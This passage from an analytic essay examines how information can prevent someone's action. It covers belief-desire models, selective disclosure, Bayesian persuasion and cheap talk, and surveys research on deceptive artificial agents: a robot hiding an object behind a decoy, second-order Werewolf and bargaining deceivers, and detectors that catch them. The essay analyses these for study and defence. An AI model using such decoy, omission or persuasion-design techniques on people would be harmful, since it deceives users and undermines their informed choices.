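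The figure for inducing also assumes that the target starts with none of the conditions and that each message supplies only one. Often the target already has most of them, and a single message can supply more than one. Wu and colleagues point out that telling someone about an ice cream truck at the park may create both the desire for ice cream and the belief about where to get it.

Repetition weakens the preventer's advantage too, because prevention has to work every time. If the employee receives ten last-minute requests in a year, and the manager has a 93.6 per cent chance of preventing each refusal, the chance of a year without any refusal is 0.936¹⁰, or about 52 per cent. By contrast, someone who wants to induce an action just once, and who has a 21.6 per cent chance at each of ten attempts, has about a 91 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

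*Determinants of behaviour and their efficacy as targets of behavioural change interventions* (Albarracín, Fayaz-Farkhad and Granados Samayoa, 2024) reviewed meta-analyses from many fields and found that programmes aimed at knowledge or beliefs change behaviour little. Among social and structural measures, policies that improve access to the behaviour have the most effect. In one meta-analysis it cites, neither informing people about vaccination nor correcting misinformation raised uptake (odds ratios of 1.04 and 0.94, where 1 means no effect). These findings do not necessarily show that messages about beliefs are weak tools for every purpose.

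But most of these programmes tried to promote a behaviour. A correct belief about a vaccine won't get someone vaccinated if they have no time to go or no clinic nearby, so the asymmetry predicts weak effects. It is easier to prevent an action by removing a belief that someone is about to act on. Albarracín and colleagues also suggest that much of the knowledge in these programmes is only loosely connected to the behaviour, whereas the manager picks out a belief on which the refusal depends. Their results do favour the manager's reallocation over talk alone in one respect, because reallocation removes a practical obstacle to doing the task.

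Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasion Should be Double-Blind*, built the asymmetry into a scoring rule for persuasive dialogues. When the persuader promotes an action, the dialogue must address both a belief and a desire. When the persuader must also overcome the other person's preference for something else, the dialogue need only address either the belief or the desire behind that preference. A language model applied the rule to three collections of dialogues. In one collection, written entirely by a language model, the evaluating model judged about 91 per cent of dialogues convincing, but only 55 per cent passed the rule. Persuasion can thus look convincing without addressing the beliefs and desires that matter, although these scores did not measure the behaviour of real listeners.

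### What adults and children expect to work

Wu and colleagues tested whether people's plans reflect the asymmetry by showing animated stories to 80 adults, 42 children aged 8 to 10 and 42 children aged 5 to 7. In one story, a monkey likes grapes but loves bananas. In the inducing version, the bananas are in a basket and the participant has to get the monkey to go to a chair. Putting grapes on the chair gives the monkey a belief about where grapes are, and taking the bananas away makes it want grapes. In the preventing version, the monkey is on the chair with the grapes and the participant has to get it to leave. Taking the grapes away changes its belief, and putting bananas in the basket changes its desire. Participants chose between a character who always proposed doing both things and one who always proposed just one.

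| Participants | Chose both changes to induce | Chose both changes to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 89% | 53% |
| Children aged 8 to 10 | 94% | 63% |
| Children aged 5 to 7 | 78% | 74% |

Adults and older children distinguished the two tasks, but the difference among the younger children was too small to count as an effect. In another experiment, 42 other children aged 5 to 7 only had to predict whether a proposed change would work. They understood part of the asymmetry, since they expected a single change to be better at preventing an action than at causing one. But they did not expect two changes to cause an action more reliably than one change.

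In the preventing stories, adults still chose both changes more than half the time, although one should have been enough. Wu and colleagues consider this reasonable if each change takes little effort and might fail. For example, if each change independently has a 60 per cent chance of working, making both raises the chance of prevention from 60 to 84 per cent.

Participants of every age also expected changing a desire to prevent an action better than changing a belief. When the single change on offer affected only the monkey's belief, adults preferred to make both changes 64 per cent of the time, compared with 42 per cent when it affected the desire. The figures were 82 and 45 per cent for the older children, and 83 and 62 per cent for the younger ones.

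Wu and colleagues identify a flaw in the comparison that weakens its apparent support for intervening early, at the desire. Changing the monkey's desire gave it bananas to go to, while changing its belief only took its grapes away and left it with no particular reason to get off the chair. Participants may have been judging the value of an attractive alternative. If their judgment was right, a manager might do well to offer the employee a more attractive option than refusing. The experiments measured what people expect of cartoon animals, so they do not establish which kind of change works better on real people.

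### Actions with more than one route

The case for prevention depends on the target having only one route to the action. An action is over-determined when the target has two or more routes to it, each sufficient on its own. Suppose the employee would refuse because of short notice, as before, but would also refuse any work for a client he dislikes, provided he believes the client can wait and the manager won't insist. Advance notice then removes one desire to refuse but not the other. As in the weaker version of the BDI model, removing one condition no longer guarantees that he won't refuse.

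The manager has to block both routes. With messages that each work with probability 0.6, independently of one another, the results depend heavily on where they go:

| The manager's messages | Calculation | Chance of preventing the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Three on short notice, none on the client | 0.936 × 0 | 0% |
| One on each route | 0.6² | 36% |
| Three on each route | 0.936² | 87.6% |

With one message per route, prevention is now as hard as inducing an action that requires two conditions, because every message has to succeed. With five routes, the chance of prevention falls to 0.6⁵, or about 8 per cent. The extra routes help someone who wants the refusal to happen, because any one of them is enough.

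The manager may not know that there is another route. If there is a 30 per cent chance that the employee dislikes the client, and the manager sends three messages that address only the short notice, the chance of success is 0.7 × 0.936, or about 66 per cent. A manager who didn't know about the possible dislike would estimate it at 93.6 per cent.

Removing the opportunity is a better option when the refusal is over-determined, meaning that either of two motives would be enough to produce it. If the employee can refuse only when his agenda is full, then neither motive will lead him to refuse unless he believes it is full. One reallocation with a 60 per cent chance of changing that belief works better than two messages aimed at the separate desires, which both succeed only 36 per cent of the time. The drawback is again that both motives remain and may lead to a substitute action.

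As with the feeding animal, past behaviour may fit more than one rule. If every last-minute request so far came from the disliked client, the manager cannot tell whether the employee objects to short notice, to the client or to both. Giving advance notice of one of that client's tasks would help. If the employee still refused, he might have a second motive or he might have missed the warning, so the manager would have to ask him whether he had heard it.

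## What a message must do to prevent an action

Even a well-chosen warning can't prevent an action if the employee misses it. The rules in the office example don't cover this problem because they assume a naive target who hears everything. Real messages can fail at several points, and Grace's attempt to tell Harold about the food truck is a simple example that shows all of them.

### Six conditions

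A message is adequate for preventing an action if it meets six conditions:

1. It reaches the target while the target is paying attention.
2. The target understands it.
3. The target believes it.
4. It changes a belief on which the action depends.
5. It arrives before the target takes the step that depends on that belief.
6. No later information overrides it while the target could still act.

Grace can fail to meet any of these conditions. She texts Harold at eleven, but his phone is in a drawer until two. She calls across the office that the truck is "in the other lot", and Harold, who parks in the south lot, thinks she means the north one. She says it is in the south lot, but she has sent him to the wrong place as a joke before, so he doesn't believe her. She tells him that the truck has raised its prices, and he believes her but doesn't mind. She remembers to tell him only at ten past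 twelve, when he is already standing in the north lot. Or he believes her message at eleven, but at half past eleven a colleague who passed the truck at nine mentions that it is in the north lot. Under Jonker and colleagues' definition of belief, Harold then believes the colleague because that report came later, even though the colleague's sighting is older than Grace's.

Meeting one of the last two conditions makes the other harder to meet. If Grace speaks early, other people have more time to contradict her, but the longer she waits, the more likely it is that Harold has already decided to go. She then has to change his mind, which is easy if he is planning an ordinary lunch but harder if he has promised to meet someone at the truck.

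If each of the six conditions holds 92 per cent of the time, given that the earlier ones hold, the whole message succeeds about 61 per cent of the time (0.92⁶). The manager, whose messages were each given a 60 per cent chance of success, is therefore already a fairly careful speaker. A failed message occasionally prevents the action anyway. For example, if Harold doubts Grace and looks out of the south window to check, he will see the truck himself.

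The fourth condition requires the most knowledge of the target. Lorini (2024), in *Designing Artificial Reasoners for Communication*, gives the example of Rob, a conversational agent whose goal is to get Ann to stop driving to work. Rob could truthfully mention money, health or the environment. If Ann cares mainly about money, the useful fact is that driving costs much more than cycling. The right message also depends on what she already believes. Suppose Rob has learned that Ann prefers her bike when the day is dry and not too hot. If she expects a dry day, truthfully telling her that it will be cool gets her to cycle. If she expects rain, she will drive even though she believes the message.

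Lorini also mentions a psychological theory that people do not take up an activity unless they believe they can manage it. In Lorini's example, the agent uses this to encourage someone, but an agent could also prevent an action by weakening that belief, for instance by telling a beginner that a climb is too hard for her.

Hunter (2014), in *Belief manipulation and message meaning for protocol analysis*, separates a message's content into claims about the world, claims about earlier messages and claims about future actions. All three are present when the manager says, "The job I mentioned on Monday has come in, and I'll send you the files this afternoon." The reminder about Monday matters most here, because the employee wants to avoid only urgent tasks he hasn't heard of before. Hunter studies network security, where an intruder tries to make an honest agent accept false claims, and separating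 the claims in a message can reveal the intruder's goal. Torres's *An Agent Framework for Manipulation Games* also lets agents pass on information about what others believe and what an action would lead to. The manager could tell the employee that the whole team regards him as the expert, or that refusing will count against him.

### Four ways of supplying information

An influencer can supply the information in four ways. These are easiest to compare when the influencer wants to prevent the action whether or not it would be good for the target. Suppose a prospector holds the mineral rights under a farmer's hill and will dig a shaft if she thinks the hill is likely enough to contain ore. The farmer doesn't want a shaft, whether or not there is ore.

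| Way of supplying information | What the farmer does | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Full and true disclosure | Gives her every survey of the hill | The surveys show ore, and she digs |
| Selective disclosure | Gives her only the surveys that found nothing | She asks whether there were others |
| Falsehood | Says that a survey found nothing when it found ore | She takes her own sample |
| Changing what she observes | Clears ore-bearing stones off the slope before her visit | She sees him doing it, or never looks at the slope |

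The ways differ most in how well they meet the third and sixth conditions. Later observations tend to confirm a full and true account, whereas any one of them could expose a falsehood. A change in the world is easy to believe because the target sees it for herself, but the belief she forms may be true or false. The manager's reallocation gives the employee a true belief, but the farmer's clearing of the slope creates a false one, because the ore is still in the hill.

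### A robot that plans what a person will see

Changing what the target observes works only if the target sees the right things and nothing else. In the simulation by Bosse and colleagues, the predator automatically observes everything the prey does. *Manipulating Mental States Through Physical Action* (Gray and Breazeal, 2014) describes a robot that does not rely on this assumption. Before moving, the robot works out what a person would see.

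The robot plays a game against a person. Each has a football and a cylinder, and has to place one of them in a goal. The person wins if the two objects match, and the robot wins if they differ. Screens hide each player's store of objects and goal from the other player, but the person can watch the robot cross from its store to its goal. The robot goes first and always has to deliver the cylinder. If the person sees the cylinder, they can win by placing their own cylinder, so the robot has to prevent them from doing that.

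The robot keeps a record of the objects around it and their positions. For each person nearby, it runs another copy of the software that maintains this record, and feeds the copy only what that person could see from where they stand. A copy can contain further copies, which lets the robot represent what the person thinks the robot knows, though Gray and Breazeal stop at two levels.

The robot plans by running a simulation of itself, disconnected from its sensors and motors, faster than real time. As the simulated robot tries a sequence of actions, the copy that represents the person updates its beliefs. The software compares these predicted beliefs with a set of goals. For example, the person should believe the robot is carrying the football and should not discover the cylinder. The software discards any sequence that exposes the cylinder and stops at the first one that meets every goal.

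Two simple assumptions replace a physics simulation. The first is that an object that goes out of sight stays where it was until conflicting evidence arrives, much as beliefs persist in Jonker and colleagues' model. The second is that an object in the robot's hand moves with the hand. As a result, every simulated action succeeds, and the robot never plans for dropping the football.

Gray and Breazeal tested three sets of goals with 113 online participants. Each watched a video of the robot's turn, filmed from the opponent's position, and then chose an object to play.

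| Goals for the person's beliefs | What the robot did | Chose football | Chose cylinder | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| See the football, not the cylinder | Carried the football in view and the cylinder behind its back | 31 | 7 | 3 |
| Not see the cylinder | Carried the cylinder behind its back | 11 | 14 | 12 |
| None | Carried the cylinder in view | 3 | 31 | 1 |

When the robot carried the cylinder openly, 89 per cent of participants chose the winning object. This fell to 38 per cent when the robot hid the cylinder, and to 17 per cent when it also used the decoy. Participants had to guess when the cylinder was only hidden, but the decoy gave them a false belief to act on.

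The participants who had seen a hidden hand then watched the same turn from a second angle, which showed what the robot was carrying. Of the 37 who had seen no object at first, 32 now chose the cylinder. In the decoy group only 18 of 41 did, since the robot was visibly carrying both objects and could have played either. Three people in that group had become wary enough to suspect another trick. Discovering the decoy also increased the number of people in the group who wanted the robot on their team in future games, from 10 to 26.

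The experiment shows that a machine can choose movements by their effect on what a person believes, and that those beliefs change what the person does. But the researchers supplied the goals, so the robot did not work out from the rules of the game that hiding the cylinder would help it win. Desire refinement gives the prey that kind of reasoning, but the prey cannot tell whether the predator has a clear view. An influencer that had to both choose its goals and achieve them would need both abilities. The participants also watched a recording, so the robot never faced someone who leaned sideways to look behind its back.

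Gray and Breazeal contrast their robot with an earlier one that played hide and seek. The earlier robot learned by experiment which visible evidence, such as tracks on the ground, would make a seeker search a particular place, then left that evidence while hiding somewhere else. This is quicker than simulating the scene when an action always has the same effect on an observer, but simulation helps when the effect depends on the surroundings. For instance, a robot putting an object on a table may block the observer's view of it with its hand. Simulation can also serve a cooperative purpose, such as correcting a busy person's mistaken belief about where something is, but it is too slow for long plans.

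### What a true message leaves out

The decoy worked because people saw a football and did not think about the other hand. Selective disclosure can exploit the same kind of oversight without any false statement. Suppose the prospector thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that a hill contains ore, and she digs only if she thinks the chance is above 50 per cent. If the hill contains ore, each borehole has a 50 per cent chance of striking it. If the hill is barren, none will. The farmer drills six boreholes and shows her only two, both empty.

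If she believes these are the only two boreholes, she reasons that a hill with ore would produce two empty ones a quarter of the time and a barren hill always would. She therefore puts the chance of ore at (0.7 × 0.25) ÷ (0.7 × 0.25 + 0.3), or about 37 per cent, and does not dig. One empty borehole would have left her estimate at 54 per cent, which is too high to stop her. Six boreholes in a hill with ore include at least two empty ones 89 per cent of the time, and in a barren hill all six are empty, so the farmer can stop her in 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.89, or 92 per cent, of cases.

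Now suppose she knows that he drilled six and that he shows her two empty ones whenever he has them. The report then lowers her estimate only from 70 to about 68 per cent, and she digs. This kind of selective disclosure works only on a target who does not know how the influencer chose what to disclose.

The naive prospector never considers that there might be other boreholes. Conradie, Manoorkar and colleagues (2026), in *The Tiglath Pileser principle and models of persuasion*, represent such possibilities explicitly, writing ◇p for "it is possible that p". They apply this to the biblical story of King David, following the historian Baruch Halpern, who argues that its author wanted to protect the legitimacy of David's successor, Solomon. The danger lay in a line of thought that a reader might follow:

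◇(Solomon is not David's son) ∧ ◇(Solomon is not David's chosen heir) → ◇(Solomon took the throne in a foreign coup)

The story's author had to keep readers from wondering whether Solomon was really David's son. In the model, readers accept claims they can check, but normally treat a claim they cannot check and its opposite as both possible. They make an exception when an episode works against the author's apparent aim, because an author would be unlikely to invent something so damaging. The story excuses David over several convenient deaths, but then describes how he slept with Bathsheba and had her husband Uriah killed. Readers who take this as a reluctant confession also accept the accompanying claim that Solomon is David's son. They never consider that he might not be, so they do not think of a coup.

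Conradie and colleagues compare this with a version more flattering to David, in which Uriah dies bravely and David marries his widow out of pity. That version would protect David's reputation, but it would give readers no reason to make the exception. Solomon's parentage would stay in question, leaving him vulnerable to a coup.

This comparison assumes that the flattering version still mentions Solomon's parentage. Under the formal rules, a story raises possibilities only about the claims it makes, so an author who left the subject out would have avoided the doubt as well. Omission therefore works when the target would not otherwise think of the question. If people were already gossiping about Solomon's father, omitting the subject would not have countered the gossip, and the author needed a claim that readers would accept. Conradie and colleagues note that readers of Assyrian royal annals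 knew that the scribes suppressed bad news, and so might worry about what had been left out.

The farmer faces the same choice. He can say nothing about the other four boreholes if the prospector is unlikely to ask about them, but if she is likely to ask, she may infer an answer from his silence.

### How far truthful information can go

Even if the prospector knows exactly how the farmer decides what to tell her, he can prevent more shafts than he would by telling her everything, provided that he commits in advance to that way of deciding. Economists call this Bayesian persuasion, after Bayes' rule for revising probabilities given new evidence. Their standard example is a prosecutor who chooses how to investigate and must report the result honestly. By choosing the right investigation, the prosecutor can get the judge to convict 60 per cent of defendants, even though the judge knows that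 only 30 per cent are guilty.

The prospector's case has the same numbers. Of every 100 hills like the farmer's, 70 contain ore and 30 are barren. The prospector commissions a survey and promises to publish the result, but he chooses how deep it goes. In three out of every seven hills with ore, the ore lies too deep for the survey to detect. His warning is the result "no ore found", which is true whenever he gives it.

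| The farmer's policy | Warnings on hills with ore | Warnings on barren hills | Chance of ore after a warning | Shafts prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 0 of 70 | 0 of 30 | No warnings | 0% |
| Full disclosure from a deep survey | 0 of 70 | 30 of 30 | 0% | 30% |
| A shallow survey | 30 of 70 | 30 of 30 | 50% | 60% |
| A survey too shallow to find any ore | 70 of 70 | 30 of 30 | 70% | 0% |

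With the shallow survey, a warning leaves the prospector believing there is exactly a 50 per cent chance of ore. She digs only if she thinks the chance is higher, so she doesn't dig. Without a warning, she knows that there is ore and digs.

No other policy can do better against a prospector who knows which policy is being used. She heeds a warning only if at least half the hills that receive it are barren. There are 30 barren hills, so at most 60 hills can receive warnings that she heeds. Using several different warnings would not raise this limit, because each would have to meet the same requirement.

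The algebra gives the same limit. By Bayes' rule, her estimates after hearing from the farmer must average 0.7, her starting estimate. Let q be the chance that she does not dig. Her estimate is at most 0.5 when she does not dig and at most 1 when she does, so 0.7 ≤ 0.5q + (1 − q), which gives q ≤ 0.6. More generally, if the target starts at p and acts only when her estimate is above t, where t is less than p, the limit is (1 − p) ÷ (1 − t). A prospector who started at 90 per cent would be much harder to stop, since the best policy would prevent only 20 per cent of her shafts. The limit does not apply to a naive target who takes every warning to mean that the hill is barren, because the farmer could stop her every time by using the survey that never finds anything.

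The shallow survey gives the prospector accurate information that does not benefit her. A threshold of 50 per cent means that she gains as much from a successful shaft as she loses on a dry one. Compared with no survey, she avoids 30 dry shafts but gives up 30 successful ones, so on average she is no better off. A deep survey would have let her avoid the dry shafts without giving up any successful ones.

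The result depends heavily on the farmer's commitment. He has to choose the depth of the survey before he knows what it will find, and publish the findings even if they show ore. The prospector has to know the depth and how often ore lies below it, and trust the farmer not to hold anything back. An independent surveyor who publishes every result could provide that assurance, but a private promise might not.

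The farmer must also know the prospector's starting estimate and her threshold. If she will dig at anything above 45 per cent, a warning that leaves her estimate at 50 per cent does not stop her, and the policy prevents no shafts. A slightly deeper survey, designed for a threshold of 45 per cent, would still prevent about 55 per cent of them. An influencer who is unsure of the target's estimate or threshold therefore does better to aim for less than the maximum rate of prevention.

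The policy fails if the farmer cannot commit to it. A farmer who had found ore would prefer to say he had found none, and a prospector who understood this would have no reason to listen to him.

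## Targets that suspect, verify and reason back

Many real targets are less wary than a prospector who sees why the farmer would lie. According to *A Dynamic Epistemic Logic with Lying and Theory of Mind Limitations*, people are generally poor at detecting deception, and one psychological theory is that they assume by default that others tell the truth.

### Talk that costs nothing

Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender loses nothing by sending it and the listener cannot check it. The farmer's unsupported claim that there is no ore is an example. It lacks the commitment that made his shallow survey credible, so it leaves the prospector's estimate at 70 per cent and prevents no shafts.

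Wolitzky (2024), in *Cheap Talk*, gives two situations in which no message can inform the listener. In the first, whatever one side gains, the other loses. In the second, the listener has two possible actions, and the speaker always prefers the same one, whatever the facts are. An influencer that wants an action stopped regardless of the facts is in the second situation. Grace is not, because she would want Harold to walk north if the truck were there, so he can believe her even after asking himself why she is telling him.

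Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied speakers whose interests partly overlap with the listener's. Suppose the prospector will certainly dig and is only deciding how deep. The best depth for her is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 metres, and only the farmer knows it. He wants the shaft 10 metres shallower than that. If she believed any exact figure he gave, he would understate the best depth, so she can't rely on exact figures from him.

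A rougher claim can still be credible. The farmer says "deep" if her best depth is above 70 metres and "shallow" if it is below. She then digs to the middle of the range he indicates, which is 85 metres for "deep" and 35 for "shallow". If her best depth is 80 metres, he would like her to dig to 70. He has no reason to lie, because 85 is much closer to 70 than 35 is.

He can credibly distinguish fewer claims when the gap between what they want is wider. In Wolitzky's version of the model, if each side's loss grows with the square of the error, N different claims are possible only when 2N(N − 1) times the gap is less than 100.

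| How much shallower the farmer wants the shaft | Most claims he can credibly distinguish |
|---|---|
| 1 metre | 7 |
| 5 metres | 3 |
| 10 metres | 2 |
| 25 metres or more | 1, which tells her nothing |

A target that wouldn't believe an influencer about the action itself may still believe it about the alternatives. Suppose the farmer knows two other hills and doesn't care which one the prospector chooses, as long as she avoids his. Each hill's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and she knows only the value of his. Without advice, she expects 0.5 from either of the others and goes elsewhere half the time. If he tells her which of the two is better, she expects two-thirds from that one and goes elsewhere two-thirds of the time. She can believe him because he gains nothing by naming the wrong hill.

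This adapts Wolitzky's example of a seller with two goods. Wolitzky warns that such results may be fragile, because a speaker who even slightly prefers one alternative might follow that preference instead of the facts.

### Evidence, penalties and second opinions

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places cheap talk at one end of a range and information that a speaker can withhold but cannot falsify, such as a certified survey, at the other. If the prospector knows that the farmer has a survey, she can infer from his silence that the hill is not barren, because he would have shown her a survey that found nothing. If there is only a 50 per cent chance that he has one, his silence raises her estimate from 70 to about 82 per cent (0.7 ÷ 0.85). She digs in both cases, so certified evidence lets him prevent digging only when the hill is barren.

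In intermediate cases, speakers can lie but risk a penalty. Suppose a shaft would cost the farmer £10,000, and half of all false statements come to light. A fine of more than £20,000 would then cost him more, on average, than lying would save, so the prospector could believe him when he said there was no ore. Similarly, a suspicious predator has more reason to believe the prey's running than its aggressive display, because a weak animal can put on the display but a slow one cannot run fast.

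The prospector can also ask a second person. Suppose a neighbour knows what is under the hill and, like the farmer, doesn't want a shaft there. She questions them separately and digs unless both say the hill is barren. If the hill contains ore and the neighbour admits it, the farmer gains nothing by lying, because she will dig anyway. Wolitzky shows that two speakers can reveal everything this way when one action is the worst outcome for both. The method fails if they can agree on a story beforehand.

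### Orders of theory of mind

Researchers rank reasoning about other minds by order. A zero-order agent, such as the predator in the simulation, has no theory of mind. A first-order agent, such as the prey, attributes beliefs and desires to others, and a second-order agent also considers that others attribute beliefs and desires to it.

Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences*, simulated a buyer and a seller at successive orders. The buyer walks to an apple or an orange and eats it. The seller watches, then sets prices for both fruits, and the buyer purchases one. The fruits' values to the buyer add up to 10, and so do their distances.

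Suppose the apple is 1 step away and worth 0.5 to the buyer, while the orange is 9 steps away and worth 9.5.

- **Zero order:** The buyer compares value with distance. The orange gives 9.5 − 9 = 0.5 and the apple gives 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so the buyer walks to the orange.
- **First order:** The seller infers that nobody would walk so far for an orange worth less than 9, and charges just under 9 for the next one.
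- **Second order:** The buyer foresees this inference and takes the apple. This costs 1 point now, but the seller underestimates how much the buyer likes oranges and charges less for one later.

A third-order seller knows about this trick, so when the buyer picks a fruit that is very close, the seller ignores the choice, much as the prospector ignores the farmer's word. A fourth-order buyer can then manage only small deceptions, when the fruits are about equally far away. Alon and colleagues stress that theory of mind produced the deception only in combination with conflicting interests.

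### Does a deeper reasoner deceive better?

*The Great Deceivers* (Dias, Aylett and colleagues, 2013) compares first-order and second-order deceivers in a version of the party game Werewolf. One of five computer-controlled players is secretly the werewolf, and the others are its victims. In each round every player accuses another, and the player the group settles on leaves the game and reveals its identity. The werewolf wins if it survives until only one victim remains. The victims follow fixed rules of suspicion, such as no longer suspecting anyone who accuses a player they already suspect.

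In *Lie to Me* (Dias, Reis and Paiva, 2013), both werewolves can work out whom each victim suspects. The first-order werewolf uses this to accuse victims who suspect it and to direct suspicion at players nobody has accused yet. The second-order werewolf can also represent what the victims think *it* believes. It avoids attention by accusing players who are already under suspicion, so that the victims think it reasons as they do.

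In ten games each, the first-order werewolf never won, while the second-order one won twice and lasted 0.6 rounds longer on average. This is weak evidence, because if the two were equally good, both wins would go to the second-order werewolf about 24 per cent of the time. The werewolves also followed different strategies, so a better first-order strategy might have closed the gap.

Sixty people then each watched a video of one version, and rated the second-order werewolf as more intelligent and better at deceiving. However, Dias and colleagues had chosen the best game for each version, so one group watched a werewolf that won and the other watched one that lost. The victims in both versions were only first-order reasoners, so they couldn't consider whether a player was agreeing with the group to seem innocent.

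*Agent-based models for higher-order theory of mind* (De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2014) used a negotiation game called Colored Trails, in which players trade with one another for the chips of particular colours they need to cross a board. First-order agents offered better trades than agents without theory of mind. Second-order agents did better still, because they took into account the competing offers that others might make. Orders beyond the second brought diminishing returns. The buyer and seller show a similar pattern in a very different task, which suggests that an influencer gains most from the first orders of theory of mind.

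### A deceiver that estimates its chances

An influencer can also take the target's suspicion into account before it speaks. *Modelling Deception Using Theory of Mind in Multi-Agent Systems* (Sarkadi, Panisson and colleagues, 2019) describes a deceiver that estimates its chance of success by multiplying three numbers between 0 and 1: how far the target trusts it, how skilled it is at reading that trust, and how confident it is in its model of the target's mind. In the paper's worked example, these are 0.4, 0.8 and 0.8, which gives a 26 per cent chance.

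A reckless deceiver lies if its estimate is at least 25 per cent, and a cautious one only if it is at least 75 per cent. The cautious threshold is hard to reach, since even 0.9 on all three numbers gives an estimate of only 73 per cent. Similarly, a credulous target believes the speaker if its trust is at least 0.25, and a sceptical one only if it is at least 0.75. A target that does not believe a statement believes the opposite.

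Under this last rule, the truth can mislead a sceptic. Suppose the farmer knows that there is ore, and the sceptical prospector's trust in him is 0.4. If he is reckless, he says that there is none, and she concludes that there is ore and digs. If he is cautious, he admits that there is ore, and she concludes that there is none and leaves. Sarkadi and colleagues call this unintended deception, and argue that sceptics can end up deceiving themselves in the way a deceiver would want.

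The result depends on treating distrust as belief in the opposite of what the farmer says. A prospector who simply ignored him would keep her 70 per cent estimate and dig regardless of what he said. A farmer who knew that she reversed everything he said could deliberately mislead her by telling the truth, but that would take a higher order of theory of mind than Sarkadi and colleagues gave their deceiver. They also leave open how an agent would arrive at the three numbers.

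### Detecting and deterring a deeper reasoner

A target can't simply decide to reason one order deeper than its deceiver. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) proposes a defence in which the target only has to notice that the other agent fits none of the types it knows, even if it doesn't understand the deception.

They tested this in a repeated bargaining game. In each of 12 rounds, a sender receives one unit of money and offers the receiver a share. If the receiver refuses, neither gets anything. The first-order receiver knows of two kinds of sender. One raises its offer after a refusal, so the receiver gains by refusing low offers, while the other makes random offers, so refusing is pointless and the receiver should accept whatever it is offered.

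A second-order sender exploits this by pretending to be random. It opens with a fairly high offer, which a bargaining sender would be very unlikely to make, and then cuts its offers sharply. The receiver cannot detect the pretence by comparing likelihoods, because a random sender is equally likely to produce any sequence of offers. The second-order sender keeps 40 to 70 per cent more than the receiver expects.

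The defence adds two checks. In the first, the receiver tests whether the offers are as varied as random ones should be by running them through a file-compression program, which shrinks a repetitive sequence more than a varied one. In the second, it tests whether its total earnings fall within the expected range. If no known type of sender passes both checks, the receiver refuses every offer for the rest of the game.

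Refusing hurts both sides, but the prospect of it forces the sender to vary its offers and pay more to avoid setting off the receiver's checks. In the settings Alon and colleagues illustrate, the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's fell by more than 40 per cent.

The prospector could apply a similar check if the farmer owned many hills. She expects 30 per cent of them to be barren, so the chance that the first four are all barren is 0.3⁴, or less than 1 per cent. If he reported that all four were barren, she would have good reason to ignore him from then on. He can avoid this by admitting to ore on most of his hills, but she will then dig a shaft on each of those hills.

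If the defence's checks are too strict, the receiver mistakes a truly random sender for a deceiver and rejects good offers. Some settings cut the receiver's earnings against a deceiver by more than half, and no single setting was best against every sender. A deceiver that knows the checks can also stay just within them, so the defence limits how much it can take but does not make it honest.

### Acting on the wrong model

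Even a target that trusts the influencer completely may not respond as planned, because the influencer may be wrong about what the target believes or wants. If Harold was going to the gym at noon, Grace's news about the truck prevents nothing. It might even make him think of Lebanese food and walk to the south lot instead. Similarly, a farmer who tells a passing prospector there is no ore under his hill may give her the idea of looking for some.

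A hypothetical example shows when this risk outweighs the benefit. Suppose a warning stops 60 per cent of the people who intend to act but gives the idea to 20 per cent of those who don't.

| People out of 100 who already intend to act | Act without a warning | Act after a warning |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 80 | 36 |
| 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 10 | 10 | 22 |

The warning helps only if more than a quarter of its audience already intends to act. An influencer that overestimates this share will cause some of the actions it is trying to prevent.

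An agent that overestimates another's sophistication makes a different kind of error. In *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia*, Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2024) paired a third-order receiver, which expects second-order deceivers, with much simpler senders in the same bargaining game. The receiver needed five rounds on average to recognise a truly random sender, while a first-order receiver needed two.

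The receiver did worse against a simple sender that raised its offer only after a refusal. The sender's low offers did not look like those of a second-order deceiver, so the receiver mistook them for random offers and accepted most of them. The sender therefore had no reason to offer more, and the receiver never saw evidence that would have corrected its mistake. Alon and colleagues suggest that similar reasoning may contribute to paranoia in people, but their evidence comes from simulations.

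An influencer can make the same mistake. If the farmer expects the prospector to believe the opposite of whatever he says, he will tell her that there is ore. But if she is naive, she will believe him and dig.

An agent that works openly can ask the other person to correct its model. Kim, Islam and Goel describe a program that introduces students to others with similar interests. Their paper appears in *ToM4AI 2026*, a volume from a workshop on theory of mind in AI (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026). When a student wrote that they lived in Atlanta but were born in Seoul, the program might record Seoul as their current location. The student could point out the mistake, and the program would trace the error, correct the record and explain the change. A farmer who hides his purpose can't ask the prospector whether she was planning to dig without drawing her attention to the hill.

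## When preventing an action with information counts as manipulation

The farmer who hides his purpose from the prospector manipulates her in the neutral, technical sense. In ordinary speech, the word "manipulation" also implies criticism, and philosophers disagree about when influence deserves that criticism.

### Persuasion, deception, coercion and manipulation

Rational persuasion means offering someone what you take to be good reasons and letting them weigh those reasons. Deception means deliberately giving someone a false belief. Coercion means applying more pressure than a rational person could reasonably be expected to resist, as a robber with a gun does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) notes that people usually contrast manipulation with both rational persuasion and coercion, but that it is unclear whether everything between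 them is manipulation. Its examples of manipulation include guilt trips, nagging, exaggeration and making someone doubt their own judgment.

Most philosophical examples concern getting someone to act. *Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle, 2021) describes manipulation as a means of getting a person to do something they were not initially inclined to do. Preventing an action fits this description if refraining counts as doing something.

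Six cases make it easier to compare the definitions:

1. **Advance notice.** The manager honestly tells the employee on Monday that an urgent task may arrive on Thursday, so that he won't want to avoid it.
2. **True claim.** The manager truthfully tells him that nobody else has the expertise for the task.
3. **False claim.** The manager says the same thing, knowing that a colleague could do it.
4. **Bluff.** A weak prey animal makes an aggressive display to stop a predator from attacking.
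5. **Omission.** Owen thinks a rock face is too hard for his sister Ruth. He truthfully tells her that two people died on it last year, but not that 400 others climbed it unharmed. Nearly all of them were experts, and he fears the number would make her overconfident.
6. **Unwanted warning.** Ruth has asked Owen to let her decide alone. He gives her a full and accurate account of the dangers anyway.

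Assume that the manager and Owen would admit what they were trying to achieve if anyone asked.

### Bypassing or subverting reason

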